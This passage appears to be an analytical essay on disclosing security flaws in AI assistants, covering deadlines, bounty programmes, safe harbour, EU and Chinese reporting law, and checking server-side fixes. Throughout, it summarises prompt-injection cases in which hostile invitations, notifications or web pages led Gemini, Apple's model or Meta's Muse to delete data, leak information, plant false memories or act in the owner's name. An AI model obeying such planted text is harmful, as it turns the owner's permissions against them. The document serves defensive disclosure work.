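Those reports mostly concern code that decodes images and sound, or drives graphics chips. Project Zero defended publishing such flaws before they were fixed by arguing that this seldom helps attackers. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have managed without the report.

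The defence works much less well for indirect prompt injection. A full account of an attack on Gemini includes the sentence used to carry it out, and anyone who can send a calendar invitation can copy that sentence. Project Zero itself explains that the bugs opportunistic attackers wait for include design flaws and others that need little further work. So there is a good case for publishing how an unfixed injection works but withholding its wording.

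The model is the easiest part of an assistant to change quickly. A vendor can put a new filter on its server in days, and every phone benefits at once. Thirty days is reasonable for that but very short for a change to Android that phone makers must then test and send out.

A set publication date also avoids arguments over whether a flaw has been fixed, which nobody outside the company can win. Silvanovich writes that this was always hard to decide for code that users never receive, and Project Zero will no longer let publication depend on it. Fixes for assistants are normally made in such code, as with Google's classifier against SafeBreach's messages.

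If a vendor tells Project Zero that it won't fix a reported problem, the team publishes the details, since the vendor has in effect said that it is not a security flaw. By the same reasoning, a company that tells researchers prompt injection is outside its programme has weak grounds for asking them to keep their findings private.

### What the reward programmes count

Google started a separate reward programme for AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks (getting a model to break its own rules) and alignment issues, but TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists prompt injection among the flaws covered. The reports most likely differ because Google pays for the effects of an injection and not for the injection itself. The programme's top category is an attack that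 changes a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", which an attacker can do by injecting a hidden instruction.

Applied to the attacks that Nassi and colleagues and SafeBreach showed on Gemini, the published categories give these results:

| What the attack made Gemini do | Closest category | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a calendar event | Changing the victim's data | Yes |
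| Send six meeting titles to the attacker | Leaking sensitive information without approval | Yes |
| Save a false name in its long-term memory | Lasting manipulation of the victim's AI environment | Yes |
| Open a window | Changing the state of an account or data | Probably |
| Report a message that nobody had sent | None | Doubtful |

The false message is the hard case because Gemini takes no action and leaks nothing, yet the user may upload confidential documents because a trusted contact seems to have asked for them. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* call this an "abuse risk", meaning harm that comes from a feature working as designed. Here, the feature is reading messages aloud. Google's view in that document was that such features often need protections and shouldn't simply be switched off.

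Other companies draw a similar line. Microsoft rates an injection in its Copilot assistants by whether it lets an attacker take another user's data or act in that user's name, and by how much the victim has to do. Meta's reward for the web page that steered Muse also went to an attack that caused actions. The rewards differ widely:

| Programme and year of terms | Flaw | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI products, 2025 | Changing a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Gemini | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
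| Google Pixel, 2026 | Lasting control of a phone, including its Titan M2 security chip, with no action by the user | Up to $1.5 million |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, 2024 | Running any code on the servers with full privileges | Up to $1 million |
| Microsoft Copilot, 2025 | The most serious flaws | Up to $30,000 |
| Samsung phones, 2024 | Running code remotely in the Knox Vault security hardware | Up to $1 million |
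| Meta Muse, 2026 | A web page that steers the agent | $90,000 in one case |

The Pixel figure, from Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026), is 75 times the top base reward for hijacking Gemini, although a hijacked assistant can reach much of what the owner would want to protect. Some of the difference is fair, because breaking a security chip can take a skilled team months, while creating a hostile invitation takes less than a day. But rewards also influence which flaws researchers look for. By October 2025 Google had paid just over $430,000 in total for flaws in AI products, compared with more than $17 million for all kinds of flaws in 2025 alone, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

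ByteDance's published commitments are the white paper's targets for how quickly it assesses and repairs flaws.

Payment can come with conditions on publication. Apple's terms require researchers to stay silent until Apple publishes its advisory, with no limit on how long that may take. A researcher who insists on a fixed deadline may therefore have to give up the money. Google asks for reasonable advance notice of publication. Its *Expanding Transparency* announces that Google will itself publish reports that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn $10,000 or more. The reports will appear at least 30 days after the fix, and researchers can stay anonymous and propose edits. The change covers Google's main programme, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the AI programme will follow. If it does, outsiders could see which injections Google considers serious.

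AI has also filled these programmes with poor reports. Google receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, and reports have become three times as long. Google stopped taking reports about its open-source products because invalid machine-written ones had overwhelmed the reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Android has a separate programme, but a tired reviewer is still likely to think that a flaw that works one time in fifty was made up.

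### Safe harbour and hacking law

A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. It matters because laws against hacking were not designed around research. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation and has no general exception for people who mean well. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a later administration can withdraw this policy, and it doesn't stop a company from suing.

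Microsoft and Meta both include a safe harbour in their reward terms, but it covers only systems that the company has authority over. Google warns in its rules that some Google-branded services run on the systems of vendors or partners, which it cannot authorise anyone to test. An assistant may send a screenshot through several companies' servers, and the researcher may not know whose they are.

The legal risk depends a good deal on the method. Nassi and colleagues sent hostile invitations to their own accounts, which harms nobody else and is easy to defend. NebuSec took full control of a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which would be hard to defend in court without the owner's permission. DARKNAVY's work on the Doubao phone falls between these two cases. Its researchers gained root access to a handset and used it to study how ByteDance's servers behaved.

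A company can also punish a researcher without going to court, by closing their account. This is a serious threat to someone whose phone, email and photographs are all tied to one Google or Apple account. A safe harbour that covers only lawsuits does not protect against it.

### What the EU and China require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on the companies that make products with software in them, including phones and operating systems. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product must:

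- send an early warning within 24 hours
- send a fuller notification within 72 hours
- send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available

Manufacturers send the reports through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must also inform affected users. These duties cover products already on the market. The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027 and will require manufacturers to have a disclosure policy and to tell other companies about flaws they find in those companies' components. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

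The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition doesn't require a mistake in code, so it could well cover an assistant that obeys text in a message. But the duty to report applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, and a researcher's demonstration doesn't count. Injections leave little such evidence, so a company that never searches its records for hostile messages will rarely have anything to report.

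China's rules, in force since September 2021, require a company to report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. If the flaw is in another supplier's component, the company must also notify that supplier immediately. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, after an Alibaba engineer reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, to its developers without promptly telling the ministry.

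China's rules also limit researchers, who may not publish a flaw before the maker has a remedy unless they have assessed the need with the maker and reported to the authorities. They also may not release tools made for exploiting the flaw, or give an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person other than the maker. A researcher in China therefore cannot set a deadline like Project Zero's, which expires whether or not the vendor agrees.

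Both systems collect information useful to attackers, but the Chinese one also tells the state about flaws that nobody has fixed or used. Microsoft argued in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to a rise in attacks by Chinese state hackers using previously unknown flaws. Microsoft inferred this from timing, and it competes with some of the companies concerned, but the two-day limit does make it possible for the state to use reported flaws this way.

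### Reporting flaws that are not bugs

Several proposals would extend disclosure to AI flaws that differ from conventional security flaws. The most detailed is *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by more than thirty researchers led by Shayne Longpre. It proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour, and a shared system for distributing reports to every company that a flaw may affect.

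The shared system may be the most valuable part for assistants. A trick such as the imitated reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested may work on many models, and a researcher who reports it to only one vendor leaves the others without a warning. Coordinators already handle this problem for bugs in shared software libraries, whose users are known, but nobody can list in advance the models that a trick will work on.

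Google objects to the broad scope because it considers a reward programme the wrong place for problems with what a model says. It asks people to report those inside the product, with details of the model and the context. It is reasonable not to pay for these reports, especially when reviewers are overwhelmed by invalid ones. But an outsider planted the false WhatsApp message, and a report sent through a button for bad answers would be filed alongside ordinary mistakes. Vendors could accept and track reports like this without promising a reward for each one.

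### One flaw, three companies

Reporting a single flaw in the Doubao phone can be complicated because ByteDance supplies the assistant and its model, ZTE makes the handset, and the operating system is based on Google's Android. Suppose a researcher outside China finds that a malicious app can draw a notice on the assistant's virtual display. When the assistant goes to tap the notice, the app removes it, and the tap lands on "Place order" in a delivery app underneath.

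Each of the three companies could have prevented this. ByteDance's model treated the notice as genuine, ZTE's software let another app draw on the display, and Google's Android delivered the tap without checking which app would receive it. The researcher should tell all three on the same day and explain what each can change. If the researcher tells only ByteDance, the company might add a filter while the other two weaknesses remain for the next assistant.

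With a 60-day deadline, the case might go like this. The dates for Google and ZTE are invented, and the others follow from published rules and targets.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher reports the flaw to all three companies |
| 2 | Time limit for ByteDance and ZTE to inform the Chinese ministry |
| 4 | ByteDance changes its servers, if it meets its 96-hour target |
| 40 | Google releases a change to Android |
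| 60 | The researcher publishes |
| 85 | ZTE finishes testing and sends the update to its phones |

From day 60 to day 85, the method would be public and owners would depend on ByteDance's new filter. Willis (2025) uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the time between a supplier's fix and its arrival in the finished product. Here that gap is 45 days. With a 30-day deadline, publication would also come before Google's change.

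The researcher sets the deadline for publishing a flaw. ByteDance's 96 hours is a target for its own staff, and a vendor's request for more time does not bind the researcher unless they agree to it or have accepted reward terms that require silence. If two researchers find the same flaw separately and set different deadlines, the shorter one applies in practice. Project Zero accounts for this in its policy, which lets the team publish once others have made the details public.

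If a researcher found only the Android part and told only Google, ZTE would not know about it. By default, Project Zero refuses to share its reports with other affected companies, because it has seen sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. Since July 2025, it has instead announced that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so, naming the vendor and product but giving no technical details. ZTE could then ask Google about the flaw, but this would help only if ZTE watched for the announcements and Google answered.

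A coordinator such as CERT/CC could set one date for all three companies and press ZTE to move faster. But if the researcher worked in China, telling CERT/CC about the unpublished flaw would break the rule against informing foreign organisations other than the maker. The researcher would also need to involve the authorities to publish on day 60, because ZTE had no remedy yet.

If thieves began using the flaw and ZTE also sold the phone in Europe, ZTE would have 24 hours from learning of the attacks to warn the European authorities. It is less clear whether ByteDance would have to warn them too. The Cyber Resilience Act treats a cloud service as part of the product if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed under its responsibility, and the product needs it to work. If ZTE had only agreed to preinstall an assistant that ByteDance runs as its own product, ByteDance might have to send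 its own warning. It would probably learn of the attacks first, since the screenshots go to its servers.

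## What happened when flaws were reported

In the documented cases, reports about AI assistants have rarely led to a prompt fix, a CVE identifier and an advisory. Only two cases have public dates for the report, the fix and publication: the notification attack on Gemini and RSAC's attack on Apple's on-device model. The other cases in the table concern Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September 2026. Muse isn't a system-level assistant, so the Muse cases are better evidence of how a large company handles reports than of how a phone maker would.

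| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Made public | CVE identifier | What users had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini obeys text in notifications | 17 August 2025 | By 14 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 | None listed | Nothing |
| Apple's on-device model obeys hidden text | 15 October 2025 | 24 March 2026 | By 9 April 2026 | None mentioned | Install iOS or macOS 26.4 |
| Any program can change Muse's dictation server | No known date before 21 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 21 September 2026 | None | Update the Mac app |
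| A hostile link exposes a Muse user's files | Not public | Clearer warning, September 2026 | 25 September 2026, through a leak | None mentioned | Heed the warning |
| Strangers can find shared Muse chats | Early October 2026 | Sharing paused, October 2026 | October 2026 | None mentioned | Nothing after the pause |
| A web page takes over a user's Muse machine in the cloud | Not public | Before 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | None mentioned | Nothing |
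| A Muse user can reach Meta's internal databases | Not public | Just before the launch | 5 October 2026, through the press | None mentioned | Nothing |

The table has no rewards column because none of the accounts gives an amount for these flaws. A vendor may have paid without announcing it. Infobae's *Meta corrigió de urgencia una falla crítica en Muse* (2026) reports that Meta offers up to $300,000 for flaws in Muse, including $130,000 for showing that hidden instructions can trick it.

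### Would the usual deadlines have worked?

Eighty-nine days after SafeBreach reported the notification attack, Google confirmed that its improved classifier stopped it, one day before Project Zero's 90-day limit. SafeBreach waited another 201 days to publish, so the public learned of the attack 290 days after Google did. Under Project Zero's rules at the time, the details would have come out 119 days after the report.

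RSAC reported its attack to Apple in October 2025. Apple released new protections 160 days later, in March 2026, with iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. AppleInsider, a news site, covered the research on 9 April, 16 days after the update.

Some organisations allow more time than Project Zero. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes flaws to vendors, reported one to Meta on 26 March 2026 and set a deadline of 24 July, 120 days later, according to vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-29630* (2026). The next table shows how long each attack would have been public before its fix if the researchers had published on the deadline.

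| Deadline | Gemini, fix confirmed on day 89 | Apple, fixed on day 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (Project Zero from 2028) | 59 days | 130 days |
| 45 days (CERT/CC) | 44 days | 115 days |
| 60 days (Project Zero from February 2027) | 29 days | 100 days |
| 90 days (Project Zero now) | 0 days | 70 days |
| 120 days (Zero Day Initiative) | 0 days | 40 days |

These figures assume that Google and Apple would have worked no faster under a deadline, which is probably too pessimistic. Google's classifier may also have been working before Google confirmed it. Even so, Apple would have had to cut its time by a quarter to meet the longest of these deadlines.

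SafeBreach does not explain its 201-day wait. It can't have been to give users time to install an update, because the fix was on Google's servers. Meanwhile, other companies that make voice assistants may not have known that an attacker could get a "yes" to a question the user never heard.

### When Meta learned of the dictation flaw

On 21 September 2026, Patrick Wardle announced the flaw in Muse's dictation setting in a post on X and published working attack code at the same time, Tech Times UK reported. The press called the flaw a zero-day because Meta had no fix ready.

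No published account gives a date for a private report. TechRadar wrote only that Meta had been informed. *Muse Mac App Security Flaw Allows Hackers to Exploit the AI Agent* (Qureshi, 2026) quotes a statement in which Meta engineer David Singleton thanked Wardle for "this report", but that could mean the public post.

According to Columbus, Meta released the Mac app on 17 September, so unless Wardle had seen an earlier version, he could have told Meta at most four days before he published. Infobae dates the Mac app to Muse's launch on 8 September, which would allow 13 days. The shorter interval is more likely because Columbus gives separate dates for the service and the Mac app. Either way, Meta had less than half of the shortest ordinary deadline.

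Meta then acted quickly. *Meta Just Patched a Major Zero-Day Vulnerability in Its Muse AI Assistant* (Gil, 2026) reports that Singleton announced the fix shortly after midnight on Tuesday. Meta had removed the setting, and Wardle confirmed the same day that this solved the problem. Because the repair was easy, its speed is weak evidence of how Meta would handle a flaw in the model.

According to Infobae, Meta did not say whether other programs could change any of Muse's other internal settings, or whether it had checked. The flaw also received no CVE identifier. Because the flaw was in particular versions of an app on people's own computers, a company's IT staff could have used an identifier to look for Macs that still needed the update.

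### Reports that got no answer

Meta was slower with a flaw in Muse's shared chats. When a user shared a conversation, Muse created a public web page with the conversation's title in its address. The security company Claroc found more than 6,800 of these pages by searching a database of addresses that computers had looked up. Most contained nothing sensitive, but Engadget's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* lists a small-business loan application and a bank's fraud alert with partial account details among the exceptions.

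Claroc sent Meta the details in early October and never received a reply, according to Punto Informatico's *Meta Muse svela dati personali nelle chat condivise*. The researchers concluded from Muse's documentation that the feature was working as designed. After the press reported the findings, Meta paused sharing while it considered changing how people could discover the links.

This sequence suggests that publicity, rather than the private report, led Meta to pause the feature. Meta might have been working on the problem without telling Claroc, but it could still have paused the feature earlier, because pausing didn't require designing anything new. Anyone who shared a chat before the pause was exposed.

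Maintainers of open-source phone agents reportedly didn't answer the researchers who contacted them either. Many of these agents began as research prototypes, and their developers may have moved on to other work. A disclosure deadline does little when nobody maintains the project. Publishing the flaws can still help users, who can fix the code themselves or stop using it.

Phone makers' responses are also poorly documented. Wu and colleagues said that two makers had acknowledged their report, which means that the makers received it but not that they fixed anything.

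It is unclear whether Zou and colleagues or DARKNAVY told ByteDance about their findings on the Doubao phone before publishing them. ByteDance changed its cloud defences while DARKNAVY was testing them, according to Shi, but it could have noticed the attacks in its own records. Without the date of a report, outsiders cannot tell whether the company met its own repair targets.

### Two descriptions of one flaw

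Wardle and Singleton agreed that an attacker first needed a program running on the Mac. Wardle urged people not to install Muse, because such an attacker could trivially turn it into "the ultimate backdoor". Singleton called the practical risk "quite low", based on how likely an attacker was to get such a program running.

Meta's staff disagreed about how serious another flaw was, in which a hostile link could expose the emails and files in a user's cloud machine. The Information obtained an internal report that rated the flaw SEV-2. The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found* says Meta typically uses this level for incidents with significant impact. According to Asianet Newsable, Meta later lowered the rating to SEV-3, and a spokesperson said the first rating had been a mistake. The attack worked only if the user pressed "allow" on a security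 notice, which may explain the change. Meta hasn't published the report, so outsiders can't judge which rating was right.

RSAC's account is essentially the only description of the Apple case. RSAC published it after Apple had reviewed it, and Fox News notes that Apple has not publicly detailed every change it made. RSAC's shorter article warns that attackers might hijack apps "and the OS itself", but its test showed much less, namely control over the text the model produced. Apple published no advisory that readers could compare with RSAC's account.

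In its article on the notification attack, SafeBreach thanks Google for its rapid work and reports that the classifier stopped the attacks. It also argues that existing defences are inadequate as long as one model receives Google's instructions and other people's text together. Google could agree that the classifier worked without accepting this broader criticism. SafeBreach sells security products and benefits from a dramatic account, but its reasoning about the design matches that of researchers who have nothing to sell.

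### Vulnerability or known limitation?

Vendors can reasonably treat prompt injection as a limitation of language models, since it isn't tied to one faulty version of the code. If each prompt that worked counted as a new vulnerability, researchers could report thousands without anyone learning much.

The argument is weaker when the text leads to an action. Someone who sends a WhatsApp message has no right to open the recipient's windows. If the message opens them anyway, the product has let a stranger use the owner's permissions, whatever the cause. Its maker can't dismiss that flaw by pointing out that all such products share the same weakness.

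The Gemini attack also depended on faults outside the model, such as the links that Gemini did not read aloud. Programmers could correct those without making the model better at resisting hostile text. The same is true of Apple's filters, which missed reversed text.

If ordinary code could have prevented the harm from a reported flaw, the vendor should treat that part of the flaw as a vulnerability, give it an owner and a deadline, and publish an advisory. The model's tendency to follow instructions in hostile text can go on a separate list of known limitations, with measured attack success rates where they exist. A vendor could avoid the stricter process by describing any failure as the model's fault, so outside researchers would have to be able to challenge the decision.

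Claroc's case shows that a feature can work as designed and still be unsafe. Someone who sends a link to one colleague may know that the page needs no password, but would hardly expect strangers to find it by searching a list of titles. Meta's decision to pause sharing suggests that it came to see this as a problem.

### Deadlines for flaws in the design

If SafeBreach is right about the architecture, Google cannot properly fix the problem in 90 days, so a researcher who set that deadline would only be deciding when to publish. Google would have to separate the part of Gemini that reads messages from the part that acts, much as Aura does, and then rebuild the features that depend on the two working together.

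But a vendor can reduce the harm much sooner. For example, Google could have stopped Gemini from opening windows in any conversation in which it had just read a notification. Meta did something similar when it paused chat sharing. Such restrictions can make an assistant less useful. Drivers and blind people have good reason to want an assistant that reads their messages aloud and then acts on them, and they would lose most from a blanket ban.

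A researcher who reports a flaw like this could set the vendor two deadlines. The vendor would have to limit what an attacker can do by the first, perhaps 30 days after the report, and say publicly by the second whether and when it would change the design. If it had no plan to do so, users could at least decide whether to keep the feature on.

Vendors might use the later date to postpone everything, so the researcher should publish on the earlier date if the vendor has done nothing, even if a better design is on the way.

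### Does a filter fix the flaw?

Google added protections after the calendar attack, but SafeBreach got past them, showing that a defence can block one method of attack while attackers can still get the same result another way.

Meta's fixes for Muse varied in effectiveness. Removing the dictation setting ended that attack because there was no longer a setting to change. The clearer warning about hostile links was the weakest fix, since the attack still works on anyone who presses "allow". A classifier falls between the two. It can stop many attacks without the user noticing, but nobody can list in advance the sentences it will miss.

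Once a researcher publishes an attack, most people who try it will copy the published wording, which the vendor can train a filter to recognise. A filter may therefore make publishing the attack safe enough, even though it leaves the underlying flaw in place. It offers less protection against an expert who writes something new.

Vendors would be more accurate if they called such a flaw mitigated and kept the report open. Google could close the report on the notification attack once Gemini stopped accepting a bare "yes" as approval for an action it had not named aloud. Anyone with an Android phone and a connected lamp could test this without a hostile message.

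### Checking a fix on someone else's server

When a vendor repairs an app, researchers can compare the old and new versions, so Wardle could check for himself that Meta's update worked. Claroc's fix was on Meta's servers, but it was easy to test too. The researchers tried some of the links they had opened before, and none of them worked.

The fix for Gemini is much harder to check. SafeBreach passes on Google's confirmation but gives no test results of its own. If a researcher repeats the attack today and it fails, the classifier may have caught it. But the model may also have changed, Google may have flagged the researcher's account, or the attempt may have failed by chance.

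Repeated attempts can rule out bad luck. If an attack fails *n* times in a row, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

*r* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

which is roughly 3/*n*. After 30 failures the true rate could still be almost 10%, and after 300 it could be 1%. At 1%, an attacker who sent a thousand messages would succeed about ten times. A handful of failed attempts is therefore very weak evidence of a fix, and the calculation covers only the wording that the researcher tried.

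Researchers can test the other explanations with a harmless control. They would send an ordinary message to the same account, ask Gemini to read it, and then openly ask it to open the window. If the window opens but the attack fails, the feature is still on and something is blocking the attack. Repeating the test on several accounts would help show whether Google has released the fix to everyone.

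Apple's case would be the easiest to measure because the model runs on the device. A researcher could repeat RSAC's 100 trials on iOS 26.4 and compare the result directly with the earlier one, keeping another iPhone on the earlier version to check that the attack still worked there. If all 100 trials failed on iOS 26.4, the true success rate for that set of attacks would probably be below 3%.

A vendor could make outside checks much easier by publishing the date of a server-side fix, the number of attacks it tested, how many got through and how often the filter blocked harmless messages. It could also let the original researcher repeat the test, and neither step would reveal how the filter works.

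According to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026), NebuSec, the company that found the weaknesses, said Meta had fixed all of them. El Balad's *ثغرة خطيرة في مساعد ميتا ميوز* adds that Meta had not confirmed this publicly, and that it was not known whether anyone's data had been accessed before the fixes. NebuSec has no obvious reason to exaggerate Meta's work, so the claim is credible, but the results of a repeat test would make it more convincing.

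Later changes can also undo a server-side fix. An old attack might start working again if Google replaced Gemini's model or adjusted the classifier to block fewer harmless messages. To catch this, researchers would have to repeat their tests after major changes, and somebody would have to pay them, since a reward programme normally pays for a flaw only once.

### When to publish, and how much

The case for early publication is strongest when users can protect themselves. According to The Hacker News, Gemini's users could have stopped the notification attack by disconnecting the Utilities app in Gemini or withdrawing the Google app's permission to read notifications. But hardly anyone had a reason to do so during the 89 days before Google confirmed its fix, because nobody had told them about the attack. Wardle's warning, by contrast, gave people a choice when Muse was getting more than a million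 downloads a week.

Early publication also makes sense when the vendor is silent or the flaw is easy to find. Claroc found the chats with one search of an existing database. Other people could have done the same, so keeping quiet would have protected Meta's reputation more than its users.

Waiting to publish is better when an attack is easy to copy and users have no good defence. Before the update, RSAC could offer iPhone owners little advice except to avoid apps that combined Apple's model with sensitive data, and most people would not know which apps those were. The Gemini attack needed only a message, so criminals could have sent it to many people as soon as they had the wording. There is no evidence that anyone used it before the fix, so the early secrecy looks justified in hindsight.

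That reason no longer applies once everyone has the fix. It might justify the 89 days that SafeBreach waited for Google, but not the 201 days that followed. People had to install Apple's update, so a short delay after its release was sensible. The news coverage came 16 days after the update, sooner than the 30 days that Project Zero used to allow, and many iPhones were probably still running the old version.

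Publishing and withholding are not the only options. A researcher can release information in stages:

1. On the day of the report, the name of the vendor and the product.
2. As soon as users can protect themselves, the danger and the setting to change.
3. After the fix or the deadline, how the attack works and how often it succeeded.
4. Much later or only to other testers, the exact wording.

The second stage carries some risk, because advising users to stop Gemini from reading notifications would show attackers where to look. The hint would have been quite strong in August 2025, when Nassi and colleagues had just described the same kind of attack through calendar invitations. Still, an attacker would have had to find a way past Google's new defence, while a user would only have had to change a setting.

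Publishing the exact wording of an attack calls for more caution than publishing ordinary attack code. Wardle's code became useless against any Mac with the updated app, but a hostile prompt can still be useful after a fix, because someone can adapt it to get past a new filter or try it on another company's assistant. RSAC's technical article shows the string of gibberish that made Apple's model follow hostile instructions, although such strings are tuned to a particular model, which limits the harm.

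Withholding the wording prevents other researchers from repeating the test, comparing assistants or checking that a fix still works a year later. Sharing the wording with a few independent testers would avoid most of these problems, provided the vendor does not choose the testers.

Wardle published complete code for one flaw and said he would present others at a security conference in November. Meta therefore had several weeks' notice that more flaws existed. Neither side has published the private messages that would show whether Meta also knew what those flaws were.

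### The cases nobody hears about

Two of the Muse flaws became public only because journalists found out about them. The Information revealed the "allow" button flaw from Meta's internal report. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) described another that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. This may have been Muse's most serious flaw. It was potentially worse than anything NebuSec showed, since NebuSec never got beyond the machine assigned to a single user.

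Reports that a vendor rejects are even less likely to become public. The researcher may accept the decision, lose interest or fear a legal dispute. Some people will have taken a reward on condition that they stay silent, and others will not have reported a flaw because the programme's rules excluded it. Criminals who find flaws have good reason to keep them secret.

These omissions could make vendors look either better or worse than they are. Researchers like to publish successes with cooperative vendors, which favours quick, friendly cases such as Google's. But disputes get more press than quiet fixes, so Meta's routine work on Muse may go largely unreported. Muse also had huge publicity and large rewards, so the five cases in three months may reflect how many people were looking for flaws.

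Two complete timelines are far too few for an average, and neither involves an assistant made by Samsung, Honor or ByteDance. Vendors could fill much of this gap without revealing any attacks by publishing how many reports about their assistants they received, how many they rejected and why, and how long the accepted ones took to fix.
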